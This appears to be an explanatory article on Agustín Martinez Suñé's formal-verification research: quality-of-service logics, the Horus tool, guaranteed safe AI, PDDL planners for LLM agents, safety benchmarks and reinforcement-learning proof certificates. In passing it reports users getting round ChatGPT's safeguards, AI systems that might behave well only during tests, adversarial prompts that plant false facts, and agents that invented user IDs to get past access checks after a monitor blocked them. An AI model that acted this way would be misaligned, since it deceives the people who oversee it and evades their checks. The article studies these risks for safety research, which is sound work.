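# Agustín Martinez Suñé on formal verification and guaranteed safe AI

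## From verifying distributed systems to AI safety, up to 2024

Agustín Martinez Suñé (Martínez-Suñé in some publications) is a computer scientist who works on formal verification and its use in AI safety. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. He has a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires, has worked as a verification engineer at the blockchain company Nethermind, and turned to AI safety in 2024. He was a research associate at the University of Oxford before becoming Science + Technology Lead of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. He also helps to run AISAR, a fellowship that builds research capacity in AI safety.

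On his profile at Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, Martinez Suñé gives the question that guides his research: "How can formal verification techniques play a transformative role in ensuring AI safety?" On an older homepage in Buenos Aires, he asked more cautiously what role the techniques could play. He has published few opinions, so his research is the best guide to what he means by the question.

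### What a proof adds to testing

Formal verification starts with a mathematical description of everything the system might do, called a model, and a requirement written in an equally exact language. It then aims to show that no run of the model breaks the requirement. *MoCheQoS* (Lopez Pombo, Martinez Suñé and Tuosto, 2023) uses an example small enough to check by hand. One service converts files and passes the results to another, which stores them. The converter spends up to 5 units of money before it hands a file over and 5 to 10 afterwards. The storage service costs nothing while it waits, then receives 10 to 50 units of data and charges 0.01 for each.

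Suppose a whole job must never cost more than 16. The separate costs can take infinitely many values, but their upper limits add up to 5 + 10 + 0 + 0.5 = 15.5, which proves that every run stays under 16. If the limit were 15, some runs could exceed it, and a verification tool would return a counterexample, such as a run in which the converter costs the full 5 and then the full 10, and the storage service takes in 50 units.

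A tester would run the two services many times and read the bills. If expensive jobs are rare, a thousand bills might all be below 15, and the tester would have no reason to doubt the lower limit. Tests can expose a fault but cannot rule one out. A proof can rule one out, but only for the model. If the storage provider raises its charge to 0.05, a job can cost 17.5 and break the limit, even though the arithmetic in the proof is still correct.

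### Quality of service in distributed systems

Martinez Suñé wrote his doctorate under Carlos Gustavo Lopez Pombo on distributed applications that choose and combine services from outside suppliers while they run. The speed and price of such an application depend on its suppliers, so each service needs a contract covering measurable qualities such as response time, memory use or price. In *Análisis automático de propiedades de calidad en sistemas distribuidos basados en servicios*, Martinez Suñé (2023) developed formal languages for describing what a supplier offers and what a client requires, and algorithms that check whether the offer meets the requirements. He treated contracts as regions in a space of possible values, which let him rank imperfect offers by how much of one region lies inside the other. He also developed contracts for qualities that vary randomly.

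In that half of the thesis a service is nothing more than its contract. The other half opens the box, and it contains the work that won the best paper award at ICTAC 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science. Lopez Pombo, Martinez Suñé and Tuosto (2023), in *A Dynamic Temporal Logic for Quality of Service in Choreographic Models*, describe each service as a finite-state machine that sends and receives messages, and attach limits on cost, memory or any other measurable quantity to each state. A "choreography" gives the protocol from above: who sends which message to whom, in what order, with choices and loops. Their logic, QL, expresses requirements on quantities that build up along a run. Costs add up, while for memory only the peak counts. One of their formulas concerns a program that fetches e-mail from a server:

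[G₃](c > 0) ⟹ [G₃; G_msg*](c ≤ 10·t ∧ m ≤ 5)

G₃ is the protocol up to the third e-mail, G_msg* is any number of further e-mails, c is the cost so far, t is the processor time and m is the memory. Unless the first three e-mails are free, the formula requires that at every e-mail from then on, the cost is within ten times the processor time and the memory is within 5.

To check a formula, their procedure lists all runs up to a chosen length k, combines the quantities along each run and passes the resulting inequalities to a solver. The solver's step always ends with an answer, because the logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a mechanical method can settle any first-order statement about the real numbers. The main theorem is that the procedure reports a satisfying run exactly when one of length k or less exists. Lopez Pombo and colleagues therefore call the logic semi-decidable, meaning that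 a search that keeps raising k will find a finite satisfying run if there is one, but may never end if there is none. To check a requirement on every run, the procedure searches for a run that violates it. Finding one refutes the requirement, but finding none up to length k doesn't rule out a violation in a longer run.

They did not settle whether any procedure could decide the full logic. Loops and unlimited message queues can give a system infinitely many states. For formulas without loops, they proved that a finite run is always enough as a witness, but they did not show how to compute how long that run might need to be. *A dynamic temporal logic for quality of service in choreographic models* (Pombo, Martinez-Suñé and Tuosto, 2025), the journal version, lists the bounded checking algorithm as a main contribution in place of the semi-decidability given in the conference abstract.

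An experiment in the thesis with MoCheQoS, the tool that implements the method, shows how much the bound matters. A user sends problems to a master program, which splits each into two tasks for a worker. One requirement was that, after the first problem is solved, the total price be at most 25 whenever a further problem is finished. With the bound k set to 18, the tool found no violation in a 7-second search. With k = 32, it found one in 35 seconds. Solving one problem and shutting down takes 18 messages sent or received, and solving two takes 32, so the violation appears only on the second problem. For two other requirements on repeated problem-solving, Martinez Suñé found no violation at k = 32, but those searches did not cover a third problem.

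### Horus and the limits of "Verified"

At Nethermind, Martinez Suñé co-developed Horus, which he describes on his Oxford profile as the first automated verification tool for StarkNet smart contracts. StarkNet is a network that bundles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money, so bugs can be expensive. Nethermind's *HORUS Open-source formal verification tool for all StarkNet developers* puts the crypto sector's losses to exploits in 2022 at $3.78 billion.

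The programmer annotates each function with a precondition, which Horus assumes when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Horus splits the program into small blocks and turns each into a query for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. Horus returns "Verified", a counterexample, or "Unknown" if time runs out. Unlike the result of a bounded search, "Verified" covers every input that meets the precondition, provided the function finishes without an error.

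The manual, Nethermind's *Formal verification of StarkNet smart contracts with language annotations*, explains what can still go wrong. Horus was an early release, and both it and the solvers may have bugs. Horus only helps users who know exactly what the program should do. A bad precondition can also make a proof worthless. For example, if a function returns 0, its postcondition says it returns 1, and its precondition says 9 equals 10, Horus marks it "Verified", because anything follows from an impossible premise.

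A less contrived example in the manual is a function with the precondition x = 2. Horus verifies the function without checking that x is ever 2. The problem appears only when the function is called by another that guarantees only x > 0, and Horus then rejects the caller. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Nethermind opened the code repository in May 2022 and made its last recorded change in March 2023.

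### What carries over to AI

Much of this practice suits AI systems. Engineers first write the requirement in a language that leaves little to interpretation. They then give each part its own contract and build the guarantee for the whole system from those contracts. Nethermind also observes that verification is most useful when the wanted behaviour is simple and the implementation is very complex. Requiring a neural network with billions of parameters never to delete a certain file reasonably fits that description.

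AI safety lacks a model that people have reason to trust. Horus could rely mostly on the program itself as its model, since it was written in an exact programming language. For an AI agent that places orders or steers a vehicle, the model has to cover whatever the agent acts on, including people. There is also no agreed specification. A supplier and a client can settle on a price below 25, but nobody has a generally accepted formula for "harm". Models and specifications took work even in distributed systems. Martinez Suñé acknowledged at the end of his thesis that how best to develop them in his own languages was still an open question and had not been his main focus. In his MoCheQoS experiment, he took the state machines from another group's automatic analysis of program code but set the price and memory limits by hand.

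### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addressed both gaps. It used the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that seek quantitative safety guarantees from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, at best a proof that outsiders can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model. Martinez Suñé is not among the seventeen authors, but they include Alessandro Abate, his later adviser at Oxford, and Tan Zhi-Xuan, a later collaborator.

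Dalrymple and colleagues make the familiar argument against relying on tests alone, but with higher stakes. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. A million safe miles may show that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. They still want testing to continue alongside other methods.

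The world model predicts the consequences of the AI system's proposed actions, the specification sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable, and the verifier proves that the unacceptable ones cannot occur or puts an upper bound on their probability. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and its specification rejects sequences that could help to make a pathogen. The verifier would prove that the risk from an accepted sequence stays below a set bound. The AI system can remain a black box, since the proof may concern only its output.

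Every such guarantee is relative to the world model, and the paper calculates how errors in the model weaken it. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then the probability of safety in the real world is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a correct proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% when ε is one in a thousand and about 99% when ε is one in 100,000. For long tasks, the quality of the model can therefore matter far more than that of the proof.

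Because no one can model people precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a set of possible human behaviours and a proof that holds for each. Martinez Suñé's contracts similarly allow a range of possibilities when they give a cost as "between 5 and 10". Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution.

They grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

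| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
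| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees, in their view, need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 gives a known measure of how much remains unchecked after a finite time, and level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes outright proof. The levels rank ambition, not feasibility, and nobody is close to a level 7 specification. A high level in one component also doesn't make up for a low level in another. If the world model is at level 1, an opaque simulator produced by machine learning, even a level 10 proof applies only to the simulator and may not hold for the real world.

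Horus fits the scales quite well. It uses hand-written rules for limited properties, and its verifier is designed to reach level 9. In the paper's example of translating program code, the preconditions on the inputs are part of the world model, so the manual's function with x = 2 is a small example of the larger problem. Horus can check the calling function and find that x may have another value, but an AI system takes its inputs from the world, which no solver can inspect in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and, if any appear, switching to a trustworthy backup.

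They also point to automated planning, which needs no separate proof afterwards. A planner searches a formal model for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and if the safety specification is part of the search, any plan it finds satisfies both the goal and the specification. Classical planning assumes a world without chance, in which every fact is either true or false. In 2024 Martinez Suñé took up a fellowship from PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). Nora Ammann, one of the paper's two coordinators, belonged to PIBBSS at the time. He spent the fellowship at the London Initiative for Safe AI, working on ways to combine such planners with language models.

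## A symbolic planner for language-model agents, 2024 to 2025

During a PIBBSS fellowship from June to September 2024, Martinez Suñé worked with Tan Zhi Xuan, an MIT doctoral student and mentor on the programme. Their project was about LLM agents, which are large language models that choose and carry out actions in several steps. A user can tell such an agent never to do something, but that instruction is only text in its input and doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply.

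In their solution, described on Martinez Suñé's Manifund project page, the LLM only translates the instructions into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language for stating objects, actions, starting conditions and goals. A symbolic planner then searches for a plan that satisfies the safety constraints, and the agent carries it out.

A PDDL description has two parts. The *domain* lists the available actions, each with the conditions it needs and the facts it changes. The *problem* lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on robot planning, uses PDDL3, a later version of the language in which the problem can also contain rules that must hold throughout the plan. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the actions and starting facts are the world model, the rules are the safety specification, and the planner acts as the verifier. Users don't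 have to trust the planner's code completely, because a much simpler program can replay a finished plan step by step and check every state.

### Two balls and four rooms

The following example is an illustration and not one of the project's own test problems. Room R2 has doors to R1, R3 and R4, and there are no other doors. A robot and ball A start in R1, and ball B is in R2. The robot can carry one ball at a time, and a carried ball counts as being in the robot's room. The robot must put ball A down in R3, and A must never share a room with ball B. Leaving out the doors and the actions, the problem in PDDL3 looks roughly like this:

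```
(:init (robot-in R1) (in A R1) (in B R2))
(:goal (and (in A R3) (not (holding A))))
(:constraints (forall (?r - room)
    (always (not (and (in A ?r) (in B ?r))))))
```

The obvious plan has four actions: pick up A, go to R2, go to R3, put A down. But it breaks the rule in R2. An LLM planning on its own might well produce it. A planner rejects it and searches until it finds a plan with ten actions. The robot goes to R2, picks up B, takes it to R4 and puts it down. It then goes back through R2 to R1, picks up A, carries it through R2 to R3 and puts it down. No shorter plan works, because B has to leave R2 before A can pass, and R4 is the only room where B won't be in the way.

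Suppose the LLM makes one mistake and writes `(in B R4)` in the first line. The planner then returns the four-action plan, and any checker would confirm that it is safe in the planner's model. But a robot following the plan would carry A into the room where B actually is.

The LLM could also define the actions wrongly even if it got the starting facts right. A modeller might reasonably delete a ball's location when the robot lifts it, since the ball is no longer on any floor. The rule would then never apply to a carried ball, and the planner would again return the short plan.

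Some of the LLM's mistakes can be detected because they make the task look impossible. If the LLM omits the door between R2 and R4, for example, the planner finds no safe plan and reports failure, which stops the agent and lets somebody look for the cause. Mistakes that make the task look easier than it is go unnoticed.

### The reported result

Martinez Suñé writes on Manifund that "preliminary experimental results suggest" that the approach ensures safety even under severe input perturbations and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). He gave a talk on the work on 9 January 2025, the date announced in *GS AI Seminar January 2025* (Lummis, 2024). The wording is stronger in the talk's abstract, published by the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars as *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents*, where the results "demonstrate" how the approach ensures safety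 in situations where ordinary LLM planning falls short.

Neither text gives any numbers. The Manifund page refers to a final report for PIBBSS for the data, but the public abstracts do not include a success rate, the number of test problems or a description of the attacks. The claim is plausible because the planner never reads the user's text, so an attack can reach it only through the translation. How much protection this gives depends on who writes which part of the PDDL. If a person fixes the actions and safety rules in advance, and trusted sensors supply the starting facts, the LLM adds only the goal. A malicious prompt could then change the robot's goal but not make it break a rule. If the LLM also writes the starting facts, a false claim in the prompt that ball B is in R4 might be enough to make the robot break one. According to the public descriptions, the LLM translates instructions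 into formal specifications, but they do not specify which parts it writes.

PIBBSS's retrospective on its 2024 programme lists the project as "Neuro-symbolic approaches for achieving quantitative safety guarantees for LLM-based agents". The planner's guarantee is a yes-or-no result about the model. A quantitative guarantee about the world would also require the probability that the model is correct, which here depends heavily on the translation.

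According to PIBBSS, the fellowship led to the offer of a postdoctoral position that took him to Oxford, and to the start of an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

### How well LLMs translate

The least encouraging figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark that compares an LLM's PDDL with a correct version. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and named translation into PDDL as the field's main bottleneck. On Planetarium, 96.1% of the PDDL problems written by GPT-4o were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues warn that proving something about a faulty translation gives "false assurance". They give these percentages their lowest grade of certainty, since the figures rest on one benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

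Newer models do far better. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, gave two open-weight models 2,550 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. Each model wrote the whole PDDL problem at once in one condition and built it in steps in the other, by calling a planning program that checked each addition and rejected any that did not fit the domain.

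| Model and method | Test problems | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole problem at once | Planetarium | 24.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model, whole problem at once | Planetarium | 34.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, whole problem at once | Saraiva and Kirste | 92.9% |
| GPT-OSS, whole problem at once | Saraiva and Kirste | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, in steps | Saraiva and Kirste | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS, in steps | Saraiva and Kirste | 99.4% |

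The jump from 34% to 93% is not purely due to better models, because the two sets of problems differ. The improvement from building in steps can be measured fairly, because both methods were tested on the same 2,550 problems. Building in steps cut Qwen's mistakes from about 180 to 6.

These conditions were easy, though, because templates produced the descriptions ("I have four blocks... I want..."), the list of actions was correct from the start, and the tasks had no safety rules. Most of the remaining errors were missing or invented starting facts, the type of mistake that put ball B in R4. The planning program rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, for example when a model used an object it had not declared. But it can't reject a false statement that is consistent, because it has no access to the real situation.

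Feedback from the planner has the same limitation. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent a planner's error messages back to the LLM so that it could repair its PDDL. In their example, the LLM leaves out a road between two places, the planner finds no route, and the LLM adds the road after receiving the error message. This helps if the road exists, but otherwise the repair could hide the failure by letting the planner return a route that uses a nonexistent road. The feedback also added little to the results. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the share of readable problems that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and feedback raised it by another 0.6 percentage points.

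### Rules that nobody states

In the ball example the user states the rule, but people often leave rules unstated because they expect others to know them. The instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby" contains no explicit rule about where the knife may go. If the translator doesn't add one, the planner could put the knife on the table next to the child.

That example comes from *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, DESPITE, tests LLMs as planners, so it doesn't measure translation directly. Each of the 12,279 tasks includes formal rules for which actions are dangerous and when. The LLM sees the actions, the goal and the relevant facts, such as a child near the table, but not the danger rules, which are used for scoring. On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, the best planner among 23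 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best on safety, but nearly one in five of its working plans was still dangerous.

Among 18 open models, the share of plans that worked ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share that avoided danger, including plans that didn't work, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer versions may well do better. Still, a symbolic planner would mostly help with producing working plans, which large models already did well, and it would not prevent dangers left out of the PDDL.

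In a smaller test, with only 25 samples, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026, *SPOC*) gave LLM agents household tasks in a simulator. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed the safety constraints in 28% of samples when the instructions included them, and in about 1% when it had to infer them. A planner could raise the 28% close to 100% wherever a safe plan exists and the model of the house is right. When the constraints aren't given, someone or something has to write them before a planner can enforce them.

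### Checking the rules once

One way to narrow the gap is to formalize the safety rules separately from each task. In SOTERIA, a system for agents that use software tools, an LLM drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people then correct them against the policy clause by clause. They do this once for each domain and reuse the rules for every task. For each request, the LLM writes a plan in a small formal language, and a program verifier checks every path through it before the agent acts. If an airline allows cancellations only after a check that no flight has been flown, the verifier rejects a plan that skips the check.

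*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on 207 tasks with four LLMs and found no violations, while the best alternative obeyed the rules at most 93% of the time. The design nearly guarantees the perfect score, since a monitor also blocks any call that would break the same rules. A more informative result is that SOTERIA completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative. *VerAct* (Nguyen) reports a similar pattern for a system in which an LLM proposes actions and a symbolic layer checks them. That system had an 80.1% success rate and no violations in 28,080 episodes. Letting LLMs check their own actions made performance 41% worse, mainly because they made mistakes about time and in arithmetic.

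Blocking unsafe actions can, by itself, leave an agent unable to complete its task. In one study covered by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by two small open-weight models, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often invented user IDs to get past the access checks. Dantas and colleagues give this result low certainty too, but it is consistent with the case for planning ahead, which was Martinez Suñé's approach. In the ball example, a monitor that stops the robot at the door of R2 leaves it holding ball A, while a planner would have moved ball B first.

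Other groups are removing people from the process instead. *An End-to-end Planning Framework with Agentic LLMs and PDDL* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM agents to write the PDDL and resolve ambiguities in the request, with no human involvement at any stage. This is convenient, but it leaves no person who might notice an error in the PDDL, such as ball B being in the wrong room.

### SafePlanBench

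Martinez Suñé planned to test his method more systematically with a benchmark called SafePlanBench. He asked for funding on Manifund to generate planning problems of different sizes with various safety constraints, and to run the method on them with several LLMs. For comparison, he also wanted to measure how safely LLM agents plan without help, using models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model o1. He put the cost at about $1,500 for a minimal set of experiments, $5,000 for standard models and $9,000 for reasoning models.

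The proposal defines failure as being unable to carry out "a robust and systematic evaluation" of the PDDL approach. Results showing no improvement in safety would not count as failure, because they would help to correct the approach.

In a later update, Martinez Suñé reported a working problem generator. Its problems resemble "gripper", a classic planning exercise in which a robot carries objects between rooms, and the user can set the number of objects, rooms and safety constraints. The first runs also gave him the idea of sorting safety constraints by how hard they make planning, using the complexity classes of computer science, and then predicting from a constraint's class how often leading LLMs would break it.

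In STRIPS, the simplest form of classical planning, each action adds some facts and deletes others. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ possible states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a huge number of them. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

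The planning problem is easy if actions only add facts and require only that certain facts are true. The planner applies every action it can until nothing new appears, then checks whether it has reached the goal. Adding safety rules that forbid certain pairs of facts from both being true makes the problem NP-complete, because each action may permanently rule out others and the planner has to choose between them. A proposed plan is still quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

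Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, and a small problem from a hard class can be trivial, so a problem's class doesn't show whether LLMs will break such rules more often. Results from DESPITE partly support the idea that they will. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the whole benchmark and compared the tasks that all seven failed with those that none failed. Plan length made a large difference to whether models found a working plan (0.99 standard deviations) but a small one to whether they avoided danger (0.21). Danger was harder to avoid when the safe plan needed more extra actions compared with the unsafe one (0.63). In the ball example, the safe plan needs six extra actions. But the LLMs in DESPITE never saw the rules, and Martinez Suñé's prediction was about constraints in the problem itself.

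His benchmark is easy to confuse with SafePlan-Bench, an unrelated test of household hazards that Yuting Huang and colleagues introduced in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025). Kim and colleagues add to the confusion by writing SafePlan-Bench without the hyphen.

In November 2025, Martinez Suñé lowered his Manifund funding target because an external grant had covered the rest. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists "SafePlanBench & Logically Constrained Reinforcement Learning" under his name as one of 15 "opportunity seeds", research grants of up to £500,000 outside the Safeguarded AI programme. In 2026 he closed the Manifund project, saying that this grant had absorbed it. Most of the donations had paid for access to commercial LLMs for "initial experimental evaluations". These fell short of the systematic evaluation he had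 promised, so the original project did not succeed by his own criterion.

He wrote in the closing note that SafePlanBench in its original form was no longer the central focus and that his work had grown into a broader agenda on formal guarantees. He named one concrete outcome, a paper on proof certificates for reinforcement learning, which involves neither PDDL nor language models. He said he was extending that work to LLM agents, the project's original subject.

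## Proofs from reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (May 2026), which Martinez Suñé wrote with Alessandro Abate, Daniel Contro, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, concerns programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs often estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these estimates contain a proof that the program will meet a requirement. The Symposium on AI Verification accepted the paper for its July 2026 meeting in Lisbon. The symposium accepted 17 full papers and four competition entries from 34 submissions, according to Schweitzer Online's *AI Verification*.

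### What training leaves unproved

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Under a fixed policy, only chance decides what happens next, so a run has a definite probability of meeting a requirement.

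Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements over time. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so F b ∧ G ¬h means "eventually reach b and always avoid h". GF b means "keep returning to b forever", and FG e means "eventually stay in e forever".

Researchers already had ways to use an LTL formula as the goal of reinforcement learning. They translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the requirement, and reward the program according to the automaton's state. With suitable rewards, the best possible policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Abate had worked on this since 2018 with Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and Daniel Kroening. They called it "logically constrained reinforcement learning", a phrase that reappears in the title of Martinez Suñé's ARIA grant.

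But training may not find the best policy. If the system has finitely many states, a model checker can calculate the probability that the trained policy satisfies the formula. If a state includes a real number, such as a position or a temperature, there are infinitely many states and this calculation isn't always possible. Tests can't replace it, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also points out. Checking that small changes in the input leave the output unchanged, as one might for an image classifier, isn't enough either, because a policy's actions affect its later inputs.

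### The certificate

The paper's example is a controller for a number x that starts at 100. At each step the controller halves x, and random noise then adds or subtracts up to 0.1. The controller must keep x from dropping below −1 before x settles permanently between −1 and 1. The automaton has three states, "not yet settled", "settled" and "failed". It needs the "failed" state because x might recover after dropping too low.

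An automaton of this type has one or more Streett pairs. Each pair consists of two sets of states, A and B, and the requirement that a run which visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. In the example, A contains the states "not yet settled" and "failed", and B is empty. No run can visit an empty set, so the run may spend only finitely many steps in A.

A certificate for the pair is a function W that gives each state a number, never below zero. It also needs a supporting invariant, which is a set of states that the run starts in and never leaves. For some fixed ε greater than zero, W must meet these conditions at every state s in the invariant:

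```
s in A but not in B:     E[W(next state)] ≤ W(s) − ε
s in neither A nor B:    E[W(next state)] ≤ W(s)
s in B:                  no condition
```

E stands for the expected value. In *The Treachery of Certificates*, a talk on this kind of proof, Neustroev (2026) compares the function to energy that constantly dissipates and so must run out. If W is 10 and ε is 1, the run spends at most 10 steps in A on average before it reaches B. A visit to B may increase W, but if the run never visits B again, its visits to A also stop with probability one. A requirement with several Streett pairs needs a separate W for each pair.

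In the example, the invariant is that x stays between −0.2 and 100 and the automaton never enters "failed". This is easy to check by hand. If x is at least −0.2, half of it is at least −0.1, and the noise can subtract at most 0.1, so x stays at or above −0.2 and never gets near −1. W is needed only to prove that x settles.

The same division applies to any rule of the form "always avoid h". Once a run has failed, it stays in A forever, so W would have to decrease forever, which is impossible. A valid certificate therefore needs an invariant that already excludes failure.

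Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduced this type of certificate, the Streett supermartingale, in 2024. Checking a proposed W is comparatively easy, but, as Neustroev stresses, finding one means searching an enormous space of functions, and the 2026 paper suggests where to search.

### Turning rewards into a proof

The value function V gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy, with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. A program that receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

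The paper has two reward designs. In the simpler one, the program receives 1 for every step in a target set and nothing elsewhere. The target consists of B together with any states from which the policy will never enter A or B again. The paper calls these states absorbing. Let C be the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). The main theorem is that

W = C − V

is then a valid certificate, provided the policy reaches the target with probability one and the expected number of steps to get there has a fixed upper limit.

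W falls because the reward gets closer. Outside the target the immediate reward is zero, so the value V of the current state is γ times the expected value of the next state. The next state must therefore have a higher value on average, and W falls as V rises.

By the paper's count, x settles in seven steps and then earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the starting value is 100 × 0.99⁷, or about 93.21, so W is 6.79. After one step, the reward is six steps away and W is 5.85. W then falls to 4.90, 3.94, 2.97, 1.99, 1.00 and finally zero, where it stays.

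The theorem assumes that the policy meets the requirement, but the proof isn't circular because it doesn't depend on that assumption. An engineer can calculate V for any policy, subtract it from C to get W, and check the conditions on W directly. If they hold, the proof is valid, even if V was a rough estimate or a guess. The theorem only explains why this W is a good candidate.

The target design depends on knowing the policy's absorbing states, which the paper calls generally unrealistic. An exception is a requirement to keep returning to a set T, for which the target is T itself. Some existing methods for training on LTL formulas reduce the whole task to this form, so the target design suits them.

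The other design needs no absorbing states. It gives a reward r_B in B, a penalty r_A in the rest of A and nothing elsewhere, and C is now r_B/(1 − γ). It also discounts only the steps that carry a reward or penalty. With ordinary discounting, as a run outside both sets approached A, the coming penalties would weigh more, so V would fall and W would rise, breaking the second condition. Without discounting on the steps outside both sets, W stays level on average.

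In the example, with a penalty of 1 and r_B set to 10, this design gives W = 1,006.79 at the start and 1,005.85 after one step, each exactly 1,000 more than under the previous design. This constant difference is specific to the example, but it shows that both designs measure how much of the journey is left.

The paper describes the penalty design as needing only the specification. That is true of where the rewards go, but the theorem's condition on their size also involves the policy. If H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps in A before B, the theorem requires

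r_B / r_A ≥ (1/γ^(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ).

For seven steps and γ = 0.99, the ratio must be at least 8.4, so the example's choice of 10 is enough. For 100 steps, it must be about 176. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how many steps the policy will take, although a wrong guess can't produce a false proof, because the direct check would still catch it. The standard argument that learning algorithms converge also doesn't apply directly, because the discounting is unusual. The paper leaves open how much trouble this causes in practice.

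### The slippery grid

The team tested both designs on a robot in a 20 by 20 grid with walls. When the robot tries to move, it goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. If a wall or the edge is in the way, it stays put. It can also choose to stay where it is, which always works. Some cells are labeled, with h for holes and a to e for places of interest.

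For each of eight LTL requirements, the team took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and one that does not. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, used the set of all reachable states as the invariant, and checked the certificate conditions at each of those states. They then calculated the true probabilities separately with PRISM, an established model checker.

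| Requirement | In words | Chance that the failing policy meets it |
|---|---|---|
| F b | Reach b | 17.6% |
| F b ∧ G ¬h | Reach b and never enter h | 45.3% |
| FG e ∧ G ¬h | End up staying in e and never enter h | 10.5% |
| GF b | Keep returning to b | 21.7% |
| GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬h | Keep returning to a and to b, and never enter h | 83.3% |
| GF (a ∨ b) → FG ¬e | If it keeps returning to a or b, eventually stay out of e | 2.1% |
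| F (c ∧ F (d ∧ GF a ∧ GF b)) ∧ G ¬h | Reach c, then d, then keep returning to a and to b, and never enter h | 7.7% |
| GF a → GF (b ∨ c) | If it keeps returning to a, keep returning to b or c | 7.4% |

All eight satisfying policies received valid certificates and all eight failing ones were rejected, in agreement with PRISM.

This is good evidence that the theorems and the code are right, but PRISM could already settle all these cases. The team did not test the method where PRISM can't be used, which is where it would be most useful. On Manifund, Martinez Suñé describes the result as "a method for generating proof certificates", while the paper more cautiously describes it as a route towards one. The value functions in the experiment came from known probabilities, so the robot did not have to learn them from experience.

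### Beyond finite systems

A table cannot list the values of V for infinitely many states, so a neural network would have to approximate V, probably from sampled runs. Both the sampling and the approximation would introduce errors, and the paper leaves their effect to future work.

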